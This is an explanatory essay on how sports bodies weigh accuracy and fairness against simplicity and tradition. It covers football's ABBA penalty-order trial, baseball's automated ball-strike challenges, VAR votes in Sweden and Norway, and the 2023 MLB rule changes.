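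UEFA, the European governing body, started the trial at its Women's Under-17 finals in May 2017. Germany and Norway were level at 2–2 after five kicks each in their semi-final. Norway, which had kicked second at the start, kicked first in sudden death and missed. Germany won with the next kick (Off The Ball's *UEFA trial new ABBA penalty shootout format*). The English Football League adopted the order for its two cups and its promotion play-offs in 2017/18 (Cardiff City FC's *New 'ABBA' penalty format to be trialled in 2017/18 EFL competitions*).

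The new order caused some confusion. In 2017 a Dutch referee used ABBA by mistake in a cup match, and the teams had to repeat the shootout three weeks later (Csató, 2020, *A comparison of penalty shootout designs in soccer*). The Dutch association then officially adopted ABBA for 2018/19. According to van Ours and van Tuijl, this also caused distress, most notably when PSV lost the national Super Cup to Feyenoord on penalties, and the association returned to the old order a season later.

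By then IFAB had ended the experiment. After a meeting in Glasgow in November 2018, IFAB (2018) announced that competitions could no longer choose ABBA, citing "the absence of strong support, mainly because the procedure is complex". The members confirmed this unanimously and without discussion the following March. In the minutes, *133rd Annual General Meeting of The International Football Association Board* (2019), IFAB described "varying degrees" of success. In the circular sent out afterwards, *133rd Annual General Meeting (AGM) of The International Football Association Board* (2019), it said ABBA had failed because "football is essentially a simple sport". In explaining its decision, IFAB published no results from the trial and did not question whether the team kicking first had an advantage.

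IFAB was open to other changes. At the same March meeting, it approved three other experiments, including one that changed how goal kicks work. It was also willing to accept some complexity, since it agreed at the Glasgow meeting that the handball law needed more detailed wording. Handball decisions had been causing controversy, and the board was responding to what people in the game expected. Few people seem to have been asking as urgently for a new kicking order, although more than 90% of coaches and players in one survey said they would rather kick first.

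The trial also could not have settled whether ABBA worked. *No Evidence of First-Mover Advantage in a Large Sample of Penalty Shootouts* (Pipke, 2025) found records of 44 shootouts played in that order. The team kicking first won 25 of them, or 56.8%. With so few shootouts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%, so ABBA may have removed the first team's advantage entirely or not reduced it at all.

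### The shrinking advantage

The 60% figure came from a 2010 study by the economists Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta. Under the old rule, the winner of the coin toss had to kick first, so chance alone decided the order, as in a laboratory experiment. The team kicking first won 60.5% of 129 shootouts held before the rule changed. It also scored more often in each of the five rounds. The gap was largest in the third, where the first team scored 77% of its kicks and the second team 64%.

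In 2012 Kocher, Lenz and Sutter extended that sample to 540 shootouts, and the first team's share fell to 53.3%, which was not significantly different from 50%. Palacios-Huerta responded in 2014 with a sample of 1,001 shootouts, in which the first team's share was 60.6%. In 2020 Rudi, Olivares and Shetty found a significant first-team advantage in 1,623 shootouts, with a share of 55%, but in 2024 Vollmer, Schoch and Brandes found no significant advantage in 1,759 European shootouts.

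A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence that an effect is absent, especially in a small sample. Vandebroek, McCann and Vroom showed this in 2018 by simulating sets of 540 shootouts, the size of Kocher's sample, with a real advantage built in. The advantage was statistically significant in only 56.5% of the simulations.

Pipke therefore collected a much larger sample, of 7,116 shootouts, from a website that records match results. Most of them date from 2011 or later, and they include women's and youth matches. The first team won 50.2%. He also ran an *equivalence test*, which starts by assuming an advantage of at least a certain size, rather than no advantage as in an ordinary test, and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Pipke could reject any deviation from 50% of more than 1.6 percentage points, or 1.8 points when he added Kocher's older data.

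The last column of the table gives the usual 95% margin of error for a sample of each size, in percentage points.

| Study | Shootouts | First team won | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apesteguia and Palacios-Huerta (2010) | 129 | 60.5% | ±8.6 |
| Kocher and colleagues (2012) | 540 | 53.3% | ±4.2 |
| Palacios-Huerta (2014) | 1,001 | 60.6% | ±3.1 |
| Rudi and colleagues (2020) | 1,623 | 55% | ±2.4 |
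| Pipke | 7,116 | 50.2% | ±1.2 |
| Van Ours and van Tuijl, 1968–2007 | 143 | 63% | ±8.2 |
| Van Ours and van Tuijl, 2008–2026 | 148 | 53% | ±8.1 |

Small samples explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Palacios-Huerta's 60.6% and Pipke's 50.2%, so the two sets of matches probably differed. The earlier researchers may have happened to collect shootouts that favoured the first team, or the advantage may have been real and then faded.

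Pipke's data on individual kicks also count against the supposed mechanism, because players whose team was behind scored about as often as others. In the model above, a first-team share of 51.8%, the highest consistent with his test, would mean that a kicker whose team is behind scores about 73% of the time instead of 75%. The worked example assumed that such a kicker scores 67% of the time.

The Dutch cup study supports the idea that the advantage faded. The first team won 63% of shootouts in the seasons up to 2007 and 53% from 2008 on, which is not significantly more than half. Van Ours and van Tuijl suggest that teams now practise penalties more, so the second team copes better with the pressure, though they call this speculation. Argentina's 1988/89 league season offers some support. Every drawn match went to a shootout for bonus points, which gave teams a strong reason to practise, and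 the first team won only about 46% of 131 shootouts. However, the two Dutch periods contain fewer than 150 shootouts each, and the ten-point fall between them could be due to chance. The kicking order is also known for only 79% of shootouts in the early decades, compared with 94% in the later ones.

One reply to Pipke's result comes from Csató and Petróczy (2026). In *Are penalty shootouts better than a coin toss?*, they point out that an advantage could still exist in a narrower and more uniform set of matches, even if it disappears in an average over every competition in the world. They found no significant effect in 268 shootouts from European club competitions, but that sample has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so it could easily have missed an advantage of 3 or 4. Pipke's World Cup sample is even smaller, with 78 shootouts, of which the team kicking first won 52.6%.

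The other reply is that the captain who wins the coin toss can now choose whether to kick first or second, so the team that kicks first is no longer random. Kassis, Schmidt, Schreyer and Sutter reported in 2021 that the team that won the toss won about 60% of 96 shootouts, although only 56.3% of captains had chosen to kick first. If some teams do better kicking first and others second, and captains know which, the right to choose could be valuable even though first and second teams win equally often overall. This sample is smaller than the one that produced the original 60% figure, so the finding deserves the same caution.

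### Whether complexity was a good reason

On current evidence, ABBA would have made very little difference to the fairness of shootouts, so IFAB avoided a needless change. But IFAB did not base its decision on doubts about the evidence. Its objection would have applied equally if the first team really had won 60% of the time, which was still the figure from the largest of these samples published by November 2018. Opponents of a reform can therefore be right about the result without knowing anything its supporters had missed.

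The reformers had a sensible objective, equal chances for equal teams, and nobody in football disputed it. Their mistake, unlike the one in the bus example, was to overestimate how unfair the existing order was, as if the council had timed its old bus on a day with roadworks.

Simplicity was still an omitted preference, because most researchers had ranked the possible orders only by how close they brought each team's chance of winning to 50%. Csató later proposed measuring it by the number of yes-or-no questions that someone who has not seen the shootout so far must ask to know which team starts the next pair of kicks. The usual order requires no questions, while ABBA requires one, about whether the pair is odd- or even-numbered. By this measure ABBA was only slightly more complex, although the measure may understate how confusing the order is to a crowd watching it for the first time.

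Some of that confusion would probably have faded as people got used to the new order. ABAB was once unfamiliar in the Netherlands, where one team had taken all five of its kicks before the other began. After the Dutch association switched to alternating kicks in 1968, a referee used the old system in a cup match between NOAD and GVAV, and officials stepped in to correct it after the players had already showered. Fifty years later, IFAB was defending the alternating order as the simple and traditional one. The ABBA trial, which lasted less than two years in a few competitions that most fans saw only occasionally, was too short to show whether people would have got used to ABBA in the same way.

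How much this matters depends on the size of the advantage of kicking first. If the first team won 57% of shootouts, keeping the usual order for simplicity would make shootouts about six percentage points less fair, and IFAB would have needed a better reason than the alternative being hard to follow. With an advantage of less than two points, a mild preference for a simple rule is enough to justify keeping the usual order.

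## Umpires and video referees: accuracy against the human element

The new kicking order offered football very little. Cameras that check officials' decisions offer more, because officials make mistakes in most matches and cameras can catch many of them. The objective is the share of correct calls. Major League Baseball could have let a computer judge every pitch, but in 2026 it kept its human umpires and gave players a limited right to challenge their calls. South Korea's baseball league let a computer judge every pitch, and football clubs in Sweden refused video refereeing.

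### How a computer judges a pitch

A baseball pitcher throws the ball past a batter and over *home plate*, a slab in the ground. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the plate decides whether the ball passed through the *strike zone*, an imaginary area above the plate. A pitch inside the zone is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. A pitch outside it is a ball, and four balls give the batter a *walk*, a free passage to first base.

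The automated ball-strike system, or ABS, uses 12 cameras around the field. They film the pitch from several angles, and software triangulates hundreds of points along its path, according to Diario Libre's *El sistema ABS debuta con cuestionamientos a los árbitros* (2026). The system then compares the ball's position above the middle of the plate with a flat rectangle. MLB (2025) defines this rectangle as 17 inches wide, the width of the plate. For a batter of height h, it runs from

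0.27·h to 0.535·h

above the ground. A batter who is 6 feet 7 inches tall has a zone from 21.3 to 42.3 inches, while for one of 5 feet 6 inches it runs from 17.8 to 35.3 inches. Independent testers measure every player, because an inch of height moves the top of the zone by about half an inch.

The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. A baseball is about 2.9 inches across, so a pitch can be a strike even when the ball's centre passes almost an inch and a half outside the rectangle.

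League officials say that the system places 95% of pitches within 0.39 inches of their true position and 99% within 0.48 inches. In spring training in 2026, the median error was about 0.16 inches. These margins matter because players tend to challenge close pitches. Teams made 175 challenges over the first weekend of the 2026 season, and Diario Libre reported that 42 of them were decided by less than 1.2 centimetres, or about 0.47 inches. Those 42 verdicts could still be right, because an error changes a verdict only if it is larger than the gap between the ball and the edge of the zone and shifts the ball's measured position towards that edge. However, the scoreboard animation shows every verdict as equally certain.

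### What counts as a correct call

The share of correct calls depends on how the strike zone is defined, and the league changed its definition several times. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional block above the plate, between the batter's knees and the middle of his torso. When the league tested a three-dimensional version, curving pitches that nicked its edges became strikes. According to MLB's guide *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), a flat zone at the front of the plate also gave odd results, because slow curveballs could clip it and then land in the dirt. No regular spectator would have called those pitches strikes. Moving the rectangle to the middle of the plate brought the calls closer to traditional ones. The league also narrowed the zone from 19 inches to 17, and in 2024 it raised the top from 51% of the batter's height to 53.5% after pitchers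 complained.

The designers therefore adjusted the definition of a strike until it matched what players and spectators already recognised as a strike. This built some of baseball's tradition into the objective before anyone had to choose between umpires and computers.

Umpires' measured accuracy also depends on how the league grades them. Sports Business Daily (2019) reported that the league put it at 97% that year, but the league allowed umpires a small margin of error around the edges of the zone. Figures without that allowance are lower. KSL's *Teams successful on 52.2% of ball/strike challenges during spring training* reports that in 2024 umpires called balls on 10.9% of pitches inside the zone and strikes on 6.3% of those outside it. Their overall accuracy must have been between 89.1% and 93.7%, depending on how many pitches were in the zone.

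Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* points out that the challenge system makes no such allowance. An umpire can therefore have a call overturned on the scoreboard in front of 40,000 people even though the league's graders would have accepted it.

### Every pitch, or only the disputed ones

Under full automation, the computer judges each pitch and the umpire announces the call he hears through an earpiece. Under the challenge system, the umpire makes the call himself. The batter, pitcher or catcher then has about two seconds to challenge it by tapping his cap or helmet, without help from teammates or coaches. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the computer confirms the umpire's call.

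Full automation is much more accurate than the challenge system. In the 2025 spring trial, teams challenged 4.1 pitches a game, which was 2.6% of the pitches umpires had to judge, so umpires judged about 158 a game. At the 2024 error rates, they would get between 10 and 17 of those wrong. In the 2026 season, players overturned only 2.3 calls a game, so the challenge system left perhaps 8 to 15 mistakes uncorrected. This is a rough estimate, since umpires may have become more accurate in 2026, but keeping human umpires clearly results in several wrong calls a game.

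Some wrong calls matter more than others, however. If a batter with three balls and two strikes doesn't swing at the next pitch, the call decides whether he walks or is out, while a mistake on the first pitch may not affect the result. In the spring trial, players challenged 6.9% of calls with three balls and two strikes and 1.9% of calls on the first pitch. They therefore challenged more often where a correction mattered most, although they were right less often there, at 44% against 57%.

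Even so, the average catcher in 2026 recovered 40% of the runs he could have regained by challenging wrong calls. Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, estimates how many runs a team loses on each wrong call and counts only the calls a player could have challenged while his team still had a challenge left.

### What the minor leagues preferred

The league tried both methods in the minor leagues, where teams develop young players. The independent Atlantic League used full automation in 2019, and the Florida State League introduced challenges in 2022. In 2024, teams in Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues, played six-game series with full automation for the first three games and challenges for the last three. That June, the league abandoned full automation in Triple-A. It said in a memo, quoted in ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A*, that players,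 coaches and fans all preferred challenges.

The league's own surveys support this:

| Who answered | Challenges | Umpires only | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-A players and coaches, May 2023 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Team personnel, 2024 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Fans, 2024 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Triple-A players and field staff, later poll | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Fans at spring training, 2025 | 69% | 31% | not offered |

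The fourth row comes from Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025). For the last row, the league asked, "Which of the following would you prefer to see moving forward?", and the published answers were "Challenge" and "Human Umpires". The league's guide later described the 69% as support for "full ABS", but the results published in 2025 show those fans chose challenges.

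The answers a poll offers matter a great deal. In 2023 and 2024 a university poll described a system in which "all pitch calls are determined by an electronic strike zone", and did not present challenges as part of it. Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* reports that support among avid fans stayed above 55% for three years. Some of those fans may just have wanted better calls, and might have preferred challenges if the poll had offered them.

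In March 2026, the same pollsters found that 73% of baseball fans accepted human error as part of umpiring, though people can accept a fault without valuing it (Seton Hall Sports Poll, *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season*, 2026). The poll also found 31% in favour of "reviewing every pitch" and 45% against. That question compared the idea to college football's replay reviews, so respondents may have pictured 150 interruptions rather than instant calls sent to the umpire's earpiece.

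The Triple-A surveys are the best evidence, because the respondents had played under both systems. If they had disliked full automation only because it was new, their opposition should have weakened with experience. Instead, support for it was 16% in 2023 and 8% in the later poll, although the groups surveyed were not quite the same. Experience did win some people over to the challenge system. Tayler Saucedo, a Seattle pitcher, wrote that he had always opposed ABS until he played with it in 2025.

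### What full automation would remove

When a pitch arrives just outside the zone, a catcher can hold his glove still or ease it towards the middle to make the pitch look like a strike to the umpire. Some catchers have spent years mastering this skill, called *pitch framing*. Full automation would make it useless. That is no loss if the objective is the share of correct calls, because framing only works when the umpire makes a mistake.

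Some players object to having technology call every pitch. Corbin Burnes, a pitcher on the committee that votes on new rules, said, "I don't think there's a place in our game for full ABS." He told theScore (2024) that many players liked the human element and the gamesmanship behind the plate. Moises Ballesteros, a catcher in the Chicago Cubs' organisation, told Cronkite News (2025) that using the technology on every pitch would end the old-school game he liked to play.

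Catchers have a professional interest in this, and a team that had paid for a good framer would lose part of its investment. These losses would be temporary, since teams would start hiring for other skills, but the craft of framing would be lost permanently. It is harder to say whether that craft deserves protection, because a batter who strikes out on a well-framed pitch outside the zone has done nothing wrong.

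Full automation also led to more walks in the minor leagues, which nobody had asked for. The extra walks made games drag and undid some of the time saved by the pitch clock, which limits the time between pitches. This objection is weaker than the one about framing, because the league could reduce walks by enlarging the strike zone.

Umpires may not prefer the compromise. According to MLB Trade Rumors (2025), Commissioner Manfred suggested that they would rather have full automation, perhaps because it would not draw attention to their mistakes. A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system in September 2025, and Manfred said the players' strong preference for challenges had been a key factor. Baseball had asked its players first and changed the design to suit them, whereas hockey's players had been able to block their league's new divisions only by refusing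 consent at the end.

The league also used surveys to decide how many challenges to allow. Minor-league games averaged 5.8 challenges when each team had three and 3.9 when each had two. Since 71% of fans at Triple-A games wanted no more than four challenges a game, the league allowed two per team. More challenges would have corrected more mistakes, so the league gave up some accuracy to limit interruptions.

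### The first major-league season

*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them (54%). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers rarely challenged, and some teams had told them not to. The 54% is not the umpires' error rate, because players challenge only a few calls and choose ones that look wrong to them.

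The catchers' advantage probably comes from sitting directly behind the plate. Challenging calls is also a new skill for them to master alongside framing. Philadelphia's J. T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75.

Not every team learned to use the system well. Cincinnati gained an estimated 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. The system made calls more accurate, but whether an umpire's mistake was corrected now depended partly on how well the wronged team judged pitches. Full automation would treat all teams alike. The effect on results was modest, though, since Cleveland still reached the playoffs.

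Challenges took up little time. In spring 2025 they averaged 13.8 seconds each, and at that rate the 4.35 challenges in a typical 2026 game would take about a minute. Games in the first two and a half weeks of the 2026 season averaged 2 hours 42 minutes, about four minutes longer than in 2025, so most of the increase must have had another cause. More walks may be part of it, since they rose from 8.4% of batters' turns in 2025 to 9.9% early in the 2026 season. The automated zone is slightly smaller than the one umpires used to call, and Houston's manager, Joe Espada, said that hitters had become more selective.

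Spectators enjoyed the challenges. On the first Saturday of the season in Cincinnati, Eugenio Suárez successfully challenged two third-strike calls in a row, each of which would have put him out. Six of the eight challenges to umpire C. B. Bucknor's calls succeeded. The home team hit two home runs that day, but the broadcaster said the loudest cheers came for the challenges, according to Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026).

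Some players were less pleased. Front Office Sports' *MLB's New ABS System Hits Fast* (2026) reported complaints that a reversed call could send a team back onto the field after it thought the inning was over. "It's just a weird game we're playing now," said Sonny Gray, a Boston pitcher. In a survey reported by Scripps News (2026), 38% of Americans said they loved the change, 20% disagreed and 42% did not know what to think.

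### If the computer is right, why not let it make every call?

A league that lets a computer overrule its umpires has accepted that the computer is the better judge, so it seems odd to let umpires make mistakes that the computer has already detected. Defector makes this objection using the example of tennis, where crowds used to clap slowly while they waited for the scoreboard to show an animated ball landing. Many tournaments have since dropped challenges and use cameras to call every line.

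Money may push baseball in the same direction. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that legal sports betting and the huge sums involved favour full automation, although the players' bargaining rights will make it difficult. The Mexican Baseball League began its 2026 season with a challenge system, but within weeks, on 22 May, started moving to one in which umpires relay the computer's calls and players can't dispute them.

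The cameras' margin of error is a poor reason to prefer umpires, whose own errors are larger. The challenge system also uses the computer to decide the closest pitches, where its margin of error matters most.

A better reply is that challenges are meant to correct the mistakes that matter most and leave the rest of the game alone. The moments players choose to challenge partly support this, although the average catcher's 40% shows that many costly mistakes go uncorrected. The case for challenges therefore depends mostly on what people want. Players who had tried both systems wanted to keep umpires and framing, and they were willing to accept some wrong calls. That preference is a legitimate reason to accept a lower score on the objective, but only for as long as people hold it. Fans who have watched a computer correct umpires for ten years may become less patient with the mistakes that nobody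 challenges. In one playoff game in October 2026, players won 10 of their 12 challenges against a single umpire.

### South Korea automates every pitch

The KBO League, South Korea's top baseball league, introduced full automation in 2024 without first using challenges. Umpires still had to announce the computer's calls, and in April 2024 one failed to announce a strike that the computer had called correctly. When the fielding team protested, television microphones picked up the umpires agreeing to blame the machine. The league dismissed the crew chief.

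Players also complained about the zone. Ryu Hyun-jin, one of the country's best-known pitchers, said it seemed to vary between ballparks, and the league published tracking data in response. After players objected to high strikes, the league lowered the zone by about a centimetre before the 2025 season. The American league had made a similar adjustment to suit its players. The Korean league did not bring back the umpires' judgement.

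Attendance passed 10 million for the first time in 2024, so the computer evidently did not drive crowds away. But attendance depends on many other things, so the record is weak evidence that fans preferred the new system.

The Korean league also gives a reason to be less sentimental about human judgement. Song, Kang and Paulsen (2026) found that the automated calls were more consistent than the umpires' calls, and that star hitters lost more from the change than other hitters. They struck out more, walked less and reached base less often. Their power hitting, which does not depend on the umpire, showed no similar fall, and a check on the previous year found no earlier decline. The most likely explanation is that umpires had been giving famous hitters the benefit of the doubt. Star pitchers showed no similar loss.

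If so, what supporters call feel for the game included some favouritism. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, because it counts every mistake equally, whoever benefits. Less famous hitters therefore stood to gain from automation in a way the figure left out.

### Video referees in football

Football's *video assistant referee*, or VAR, watches the match on screens and advises the referee. IFAB, which had also run the penalty trial, added VAR to the laws of the game in 2018. VAR originally covered goals, penalties, straight red cards and mistaken identity. For most judgements, the video official is supposed to step in only when the referee has made a "clear and obvious" error, and the referee makes the final decision.

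Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, analysed 804 trial-period matches for IFAB and found that the share of correct decisions in those four categories rose from 93% to 98.9%. The English Premier League reported figures of 82% before VAR and 96% in the 2023/24 season. By these figures, VAR removed about five sixths of the errors in the trial and more than three quarters in England.

The two starting points, 93% and 82%, differ so much because the studies covered different leagues and incidents and relied on different judges. Cameras can measure whether a pitch touched the strike zone, but whether a tackle was a foul is often a matter of opinion, so "correct" mostly means that a panel of experts agreed. Both sets of figures come from organisations that had an interest in showing that VAR worked. The improvement is probably real, since a second look should catch many obvious mistakes,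 but its exact size is uncertain.

Supporters who oppose VAR object to its effect on goal celebrations and rarely dispute that it corrects errors. Crowds used to celebrate as soon as the ball went in, but now they have to wonder whether an official is reviewing a possible offside from 20 seconds earlier. Wolverhampton Wanderers made this argument in 2024, when the club proposed that the Premier League abolish VAR, and also complained that long checks confused people in the stadium. The other 19 clubs voted to keep VAR.

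Baseball and football both kept a human official and used cameras to correct him. Baseball already has a pause after each pitch, the player asks for the review himself, and the crowd sees the answer within about 15 seconds. In football, an official whom nobody in the stadium can see may interrupt the most exciting moment of the match, and the check can take minutes. Much of the complaint is therefore about how football uses video. Faster or better explained checks would answer part of it, but they would not restore the certainty fans used to have in the first few seconds after a goal.

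### Swedish and Norwegian clubs vote

Swedish clubs were unusually free to refuse VAR. Swedish rules require members to hold a majority of the votes in a club, so supporters can join, attend the annual meeting and instruct the board. Members of many clubs voted against VAR. In April 2024 the Swedish football association dropped its plan to introduce it because 18 of the 32 clubs in the top two divisions were opposed.

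The Swedish supporters had watched VAR for years in foreign leagues and international tournaments, so they knew what they were opposing. Some of their opposition could still have been status quo bias, because they had not tried VAR in their own league.

Norway's top division introduced VAR in 2023, and protests grew as it was used. In July 2024 supporters threw fishcakes and tennis balls onto the pitch during a match between Rosenborg and Lillestrøm, and the referee abandoned the game. In January 2025 the clubs in the top two divisions voted 19 to 13 to recommend scrapping VAR. By then it had been in use for two full seasons, so its novelty could no longer be the main objection, although slow and clumsy use may have made it look worse than it had to.

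The clubs' vote was only a recommendation. In March 2025 the Norwegian football federation's general assembly, which also represents regional associations and amateur clubs, voted to keep VAR and try to improve it. The two votes had opposite results because different people took part. Supporters at top-division matches bear most of the loss when a check interrupts a celebration, while many of the delegates who outvoted the top clubs came from parts of the game where VAR is never used. Those delegates may still have had good reasons, such as sparing referees the blame for obvious mistakes, but their vote is a poor measure of how much supporters in the stands have lost.

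Football has also begun to test a method closer to baseball's. FIFA used Football Video Support at the 2024 Under-20 Women's World Cup. Each coach can ask the referee to review two decisions, and successful requests don't count towards that limit. FIFA developed the system mainly for competitions that can't afford a full VAR operation. It also leaves most of the match uninterrupted, although officials still check every goal.

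## Baseball analytics: winning more and entertaining less

Three years before it let players challenge the umpire, Major League Baseball changed several rules to undo a side effect of its clubs' success at finding ways to win. Since the early 2000s, clubs had hired statisticians to work out which players and tactics won the most games. It was sensible for clubs to maximise wins, and the statisticians were good at it. But games grew longer, batters struck out more often, and fielders and runners had less to do.

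Theo Epstein was one of the best-known executives behind the change. He built championship teams at the Boston Red Sox and the Chicago Cubs, who had gone 86 and 108 years without a title. When he left the Cubs in November 2020, he said that executives like him had "unwittingly had a negative impact on the aesthetic value of the game", according to NBC Sports Chicago's *How Epstein, MLB can address ‘entertainment value’ problem*. The Daily Herald also reported that he took some of the responsibility. A commentator on WUKY radio (2020) compared his remarks to Edison apologising for electric light because it had ruined stargazing.

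### What a strikeout costs

Analysts compare players by estimating how many runs each outcome of a *plate appearance*, one batter's turn, is worth to his team. Each team bats in nine innings, and its half of an inning lasts until three of its players are out. Let R be the average number of runs that teams go on to score in the rest of a half-inning from a given position, meaning which bases have runners on them and how many players are already out. The *run value* of an outcome is

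runs scored on the play + R(after) − R(before)

averaged over all the positions in which it happens. In round figures, a home run, which is usually a hit over the outfield fence, is worth about 1.4 runs. A single, a hit that takes the batter to first base, is worth about 0.45 and a walk about 0.3, while an out costs about 0.25.

A strikeout reduces the runs a team can expect to score by almost the same amount as any other out. This is because a batter who hits the ball to a fielder sometimes moves a runner forward and sometimes lets the fielders put out two players at once, and the two effects roughly cancel.

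Two invented batters show what follows from these values.

| Per 100 plate appearances | Contact hitter | Power hitter |
|---|---|---|
| Singles | 26 | 13 |
| Home runs | 1 | 6 |
| Walks | 5 | 12 |
| Strikeouts | 10 | 30 |
| Other outs | 58 | 39 |
| Total run value | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Balls hit into the field of play | 84 | 52 |

The contact hitter is much better by the traditional measure, *batting average*, which is hits divided by plate appearances, not counting walks. He bats .284 and the power hitter bats .216. But over a season of 600 plate appearances, the power hitter is worth 18 more runs, or nearly two wins by the usual rule that ten runs make a win. A club that wants to win should hire the power hitter, even though he strikes out three times as often and gives the fielders far less to do. NBC Sports Chicago describes a trend that favoured patient power hitters over contact hitters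 such as DJ LeMahieu, whom the Cubs sent to Colorado after Epstein took over.

### Shifts and fresh pitchers

Clubs also learned where to put their fielders. Many left-handed batters hit most of their ground balls to the right side of the infield, so clubs moved a third infielder there, a tactic known as the *shift*. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts*, reports that teams used the shift in 93% of Corey Seager's plate appearances in 2022. That season, with nobody on base, left-handers got a hit on 27.5% of the balls they put in play, compared with 29.1% for right-handers, who faced the shift less often. Spectators now often saw a sharply hit ground ball become an out when it would once have been a single. The shift also gave left-handers another reason to try to hit the ball over the fielders.

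Pitchers tire, and batters do better once they have seen a pitcher several times in one game, so a club gives up fewer runs if it replaces a pitcher early with a fresh one who can throw as hard as possible for an inning. In 2026 the average fastball travelled at 94.8 mph, up from 91.9 mph in 2008, according to KSL's *The fast get faster*. Starting pitchers got about 15 of the 27 outs on average. They finished only 21 games all season, compared with 510 in 1981, even though a strike shortened that season. Each mid-inning change stops play while the new pitcher warms up, and faster pitches lead to more strikeouts.

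Home runs, walks and strikeouts usually leave the fielders with nothing to do. In roughly the first half of the 2026 season, they made up 34.1% of plate appearances (22.0% strikeouts, 9.1% walks and 3.0% home runs), according to totals from StatMuse. Polora's *How much shorter are baseball games since the pitch clock?* (2026) reports that strikeouts rose from about 9 a game in 1981 to about 17 in 2021. With around 76 plate appearances in a game, that is a rise from 12% to 22% of plate appearances. Home runs were rarer in 1981, so the three outcomes probably made up less than a quarter of the total then.

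Over the same 40 years, the average nine-inning game lengthened from 2 hours 33 minutes to 3 hours 10 minutes. David W. Smith, who founded an archive of game records, concluded in 2018 that the main cause was an increase in the number of pitches, and that strikeouts take more pitches than other outs. Players were also waiting longer between pitches. Analytics can explain only part of the increase in game length, since games were getting longer well before most clubs employed statisticians.

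### Why no club could fix it

Every win for one club is a loss for another, so the 30 clubs always average 81 wins in a season of 162 games. Suppose the first club to adopt the new style earns an extra $10 million a year by winning more, but each club that adopts it makes baseball a little duller, which costs every club $1 million a year. The first club gains $9 million. If all 30 clubs adopt the style, the extra wins cancel out and each club is $30 million worse off than before. A club that then returned to the old style would recover $1 million from happier fans but lose $10 million by losing more games.

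The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a club gains more from winning than it loses from its own share of the damage. The planner in the bus example could have added the market stop to the formula, but a club that added entertainment to its formula would mainly lose more games. The league could solve the problem by changing the rules for everyone, which left each club free to maximise wins under the new constraints. Epstein, who had joined the league's management team, helped push the changes through, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *MLB adopts pitch clock, shift limits, bigger bases for 2023*.

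### The rules of 2023

Castrovince (2023), in *Pitch timer, shift restrictions among announced rule changes for '23*, sets out the three main changes:

- *The pitch clock* gives the pitcher 15 seconds to start his next throw when the bases are empty and 20 seconds when there is a runner. If he is late, the umpire adds a ball to the count. A batter who is not ready with 8 seconds left gets a strike. The pitcher may also interrupt play only twice per batter to check on a runner. If he throws to a base a third time and fails to get the runner out, the runner advances.
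- *The shift limit* requires two infielders on each side of second base, with all four inside the infield's outer edge.
- *The larger bases* are 18 inches square instead of 15, which shortens the run from first to second base by 4.5 inches. Their main purpose was to prevent collisions.

The league had tried each rule in about 8,000 minor-league games. The clock shortened those games by about 26 minutes. Attempts to steal a base, in which a runner runs for the next base without waiting for a hit, rose from 2.23 a game in 2019 to 2.83 in 2022. The league then gave major-league pitchers an extra second or two on the clock.

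Commissioner Manfred said research had shown that fans clearly wanted a better pace, more balls in play and more chances to see players' athleticism. The league's announcement did not include the survey questions or percentages, so it is hard to tell how strongly fans felt or whether they had been asking for these particular rules.

The same committee that later approved ball-strike challenges made the decision. Its four players voted against the clock and the shift limit and for the larger bases, according to Associated Press' *MLB adopts pitch clock, shift limits, bigger bases for 2023* (2022). They held only four of the eleven votes, so they could not block the changes they opposed.

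### What changed on the field and in the stands

| Season | Average nine-inning game | Batting average | Attendance (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3:04 | .243 | 64.6 |
| 2023 | 2:40 | .248 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | 2:36 | .243 | 71.35 |
| 2025 | 2:38 | .245 | 71.41 |
| 2026 | 2:42 | .244 | 71.75 |

(The attendance figures for 2022 and 2023 follow from the published total for 2024 and the yearly growth rates.)

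The pitch clock is the main reason games got shorter. The average game time fell by 24 minutes from one season to the next, close to what the minor-league trials had suggested, and by at least 18 minutes for every club, according to Polora's figures. Only three games in 2025 lasted three and a half hours or more, compared with 391 in 2021, according to *MLB attendance reaches 71.4 million* (2025). Strikeouts were about as common in 2026 as in 2021, so the time saved came from less waiting rather than more action.

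Games are now six minutes longer than in 2024, partly because of ball-strike challenges, according to Associated Press' *MLB average game time up nearly 4 minutes to 2:42*. Manfred called the extra time "a price I'm prepared to pay" for more accurate calls, in an interview quoted in Front Office Sports' *MLB Sees Longer Games but Higher Attendance Early in ABS Era* (2026).

Stolen bases rose from about 2,500 in 2022 to 3,617 in 2024, a total reported by Front Office Sports. In the first half of 2026, runners stole 1.37 bases a game, a little below the 2024 rate of 1.49. The new rules almost certainly caused most of the rise, since trials of them had produced a similar rise. But the shorter distance between bases, the limit on checking runners and the pitch clock took effect together, so the league totals can't show how much each contributed.

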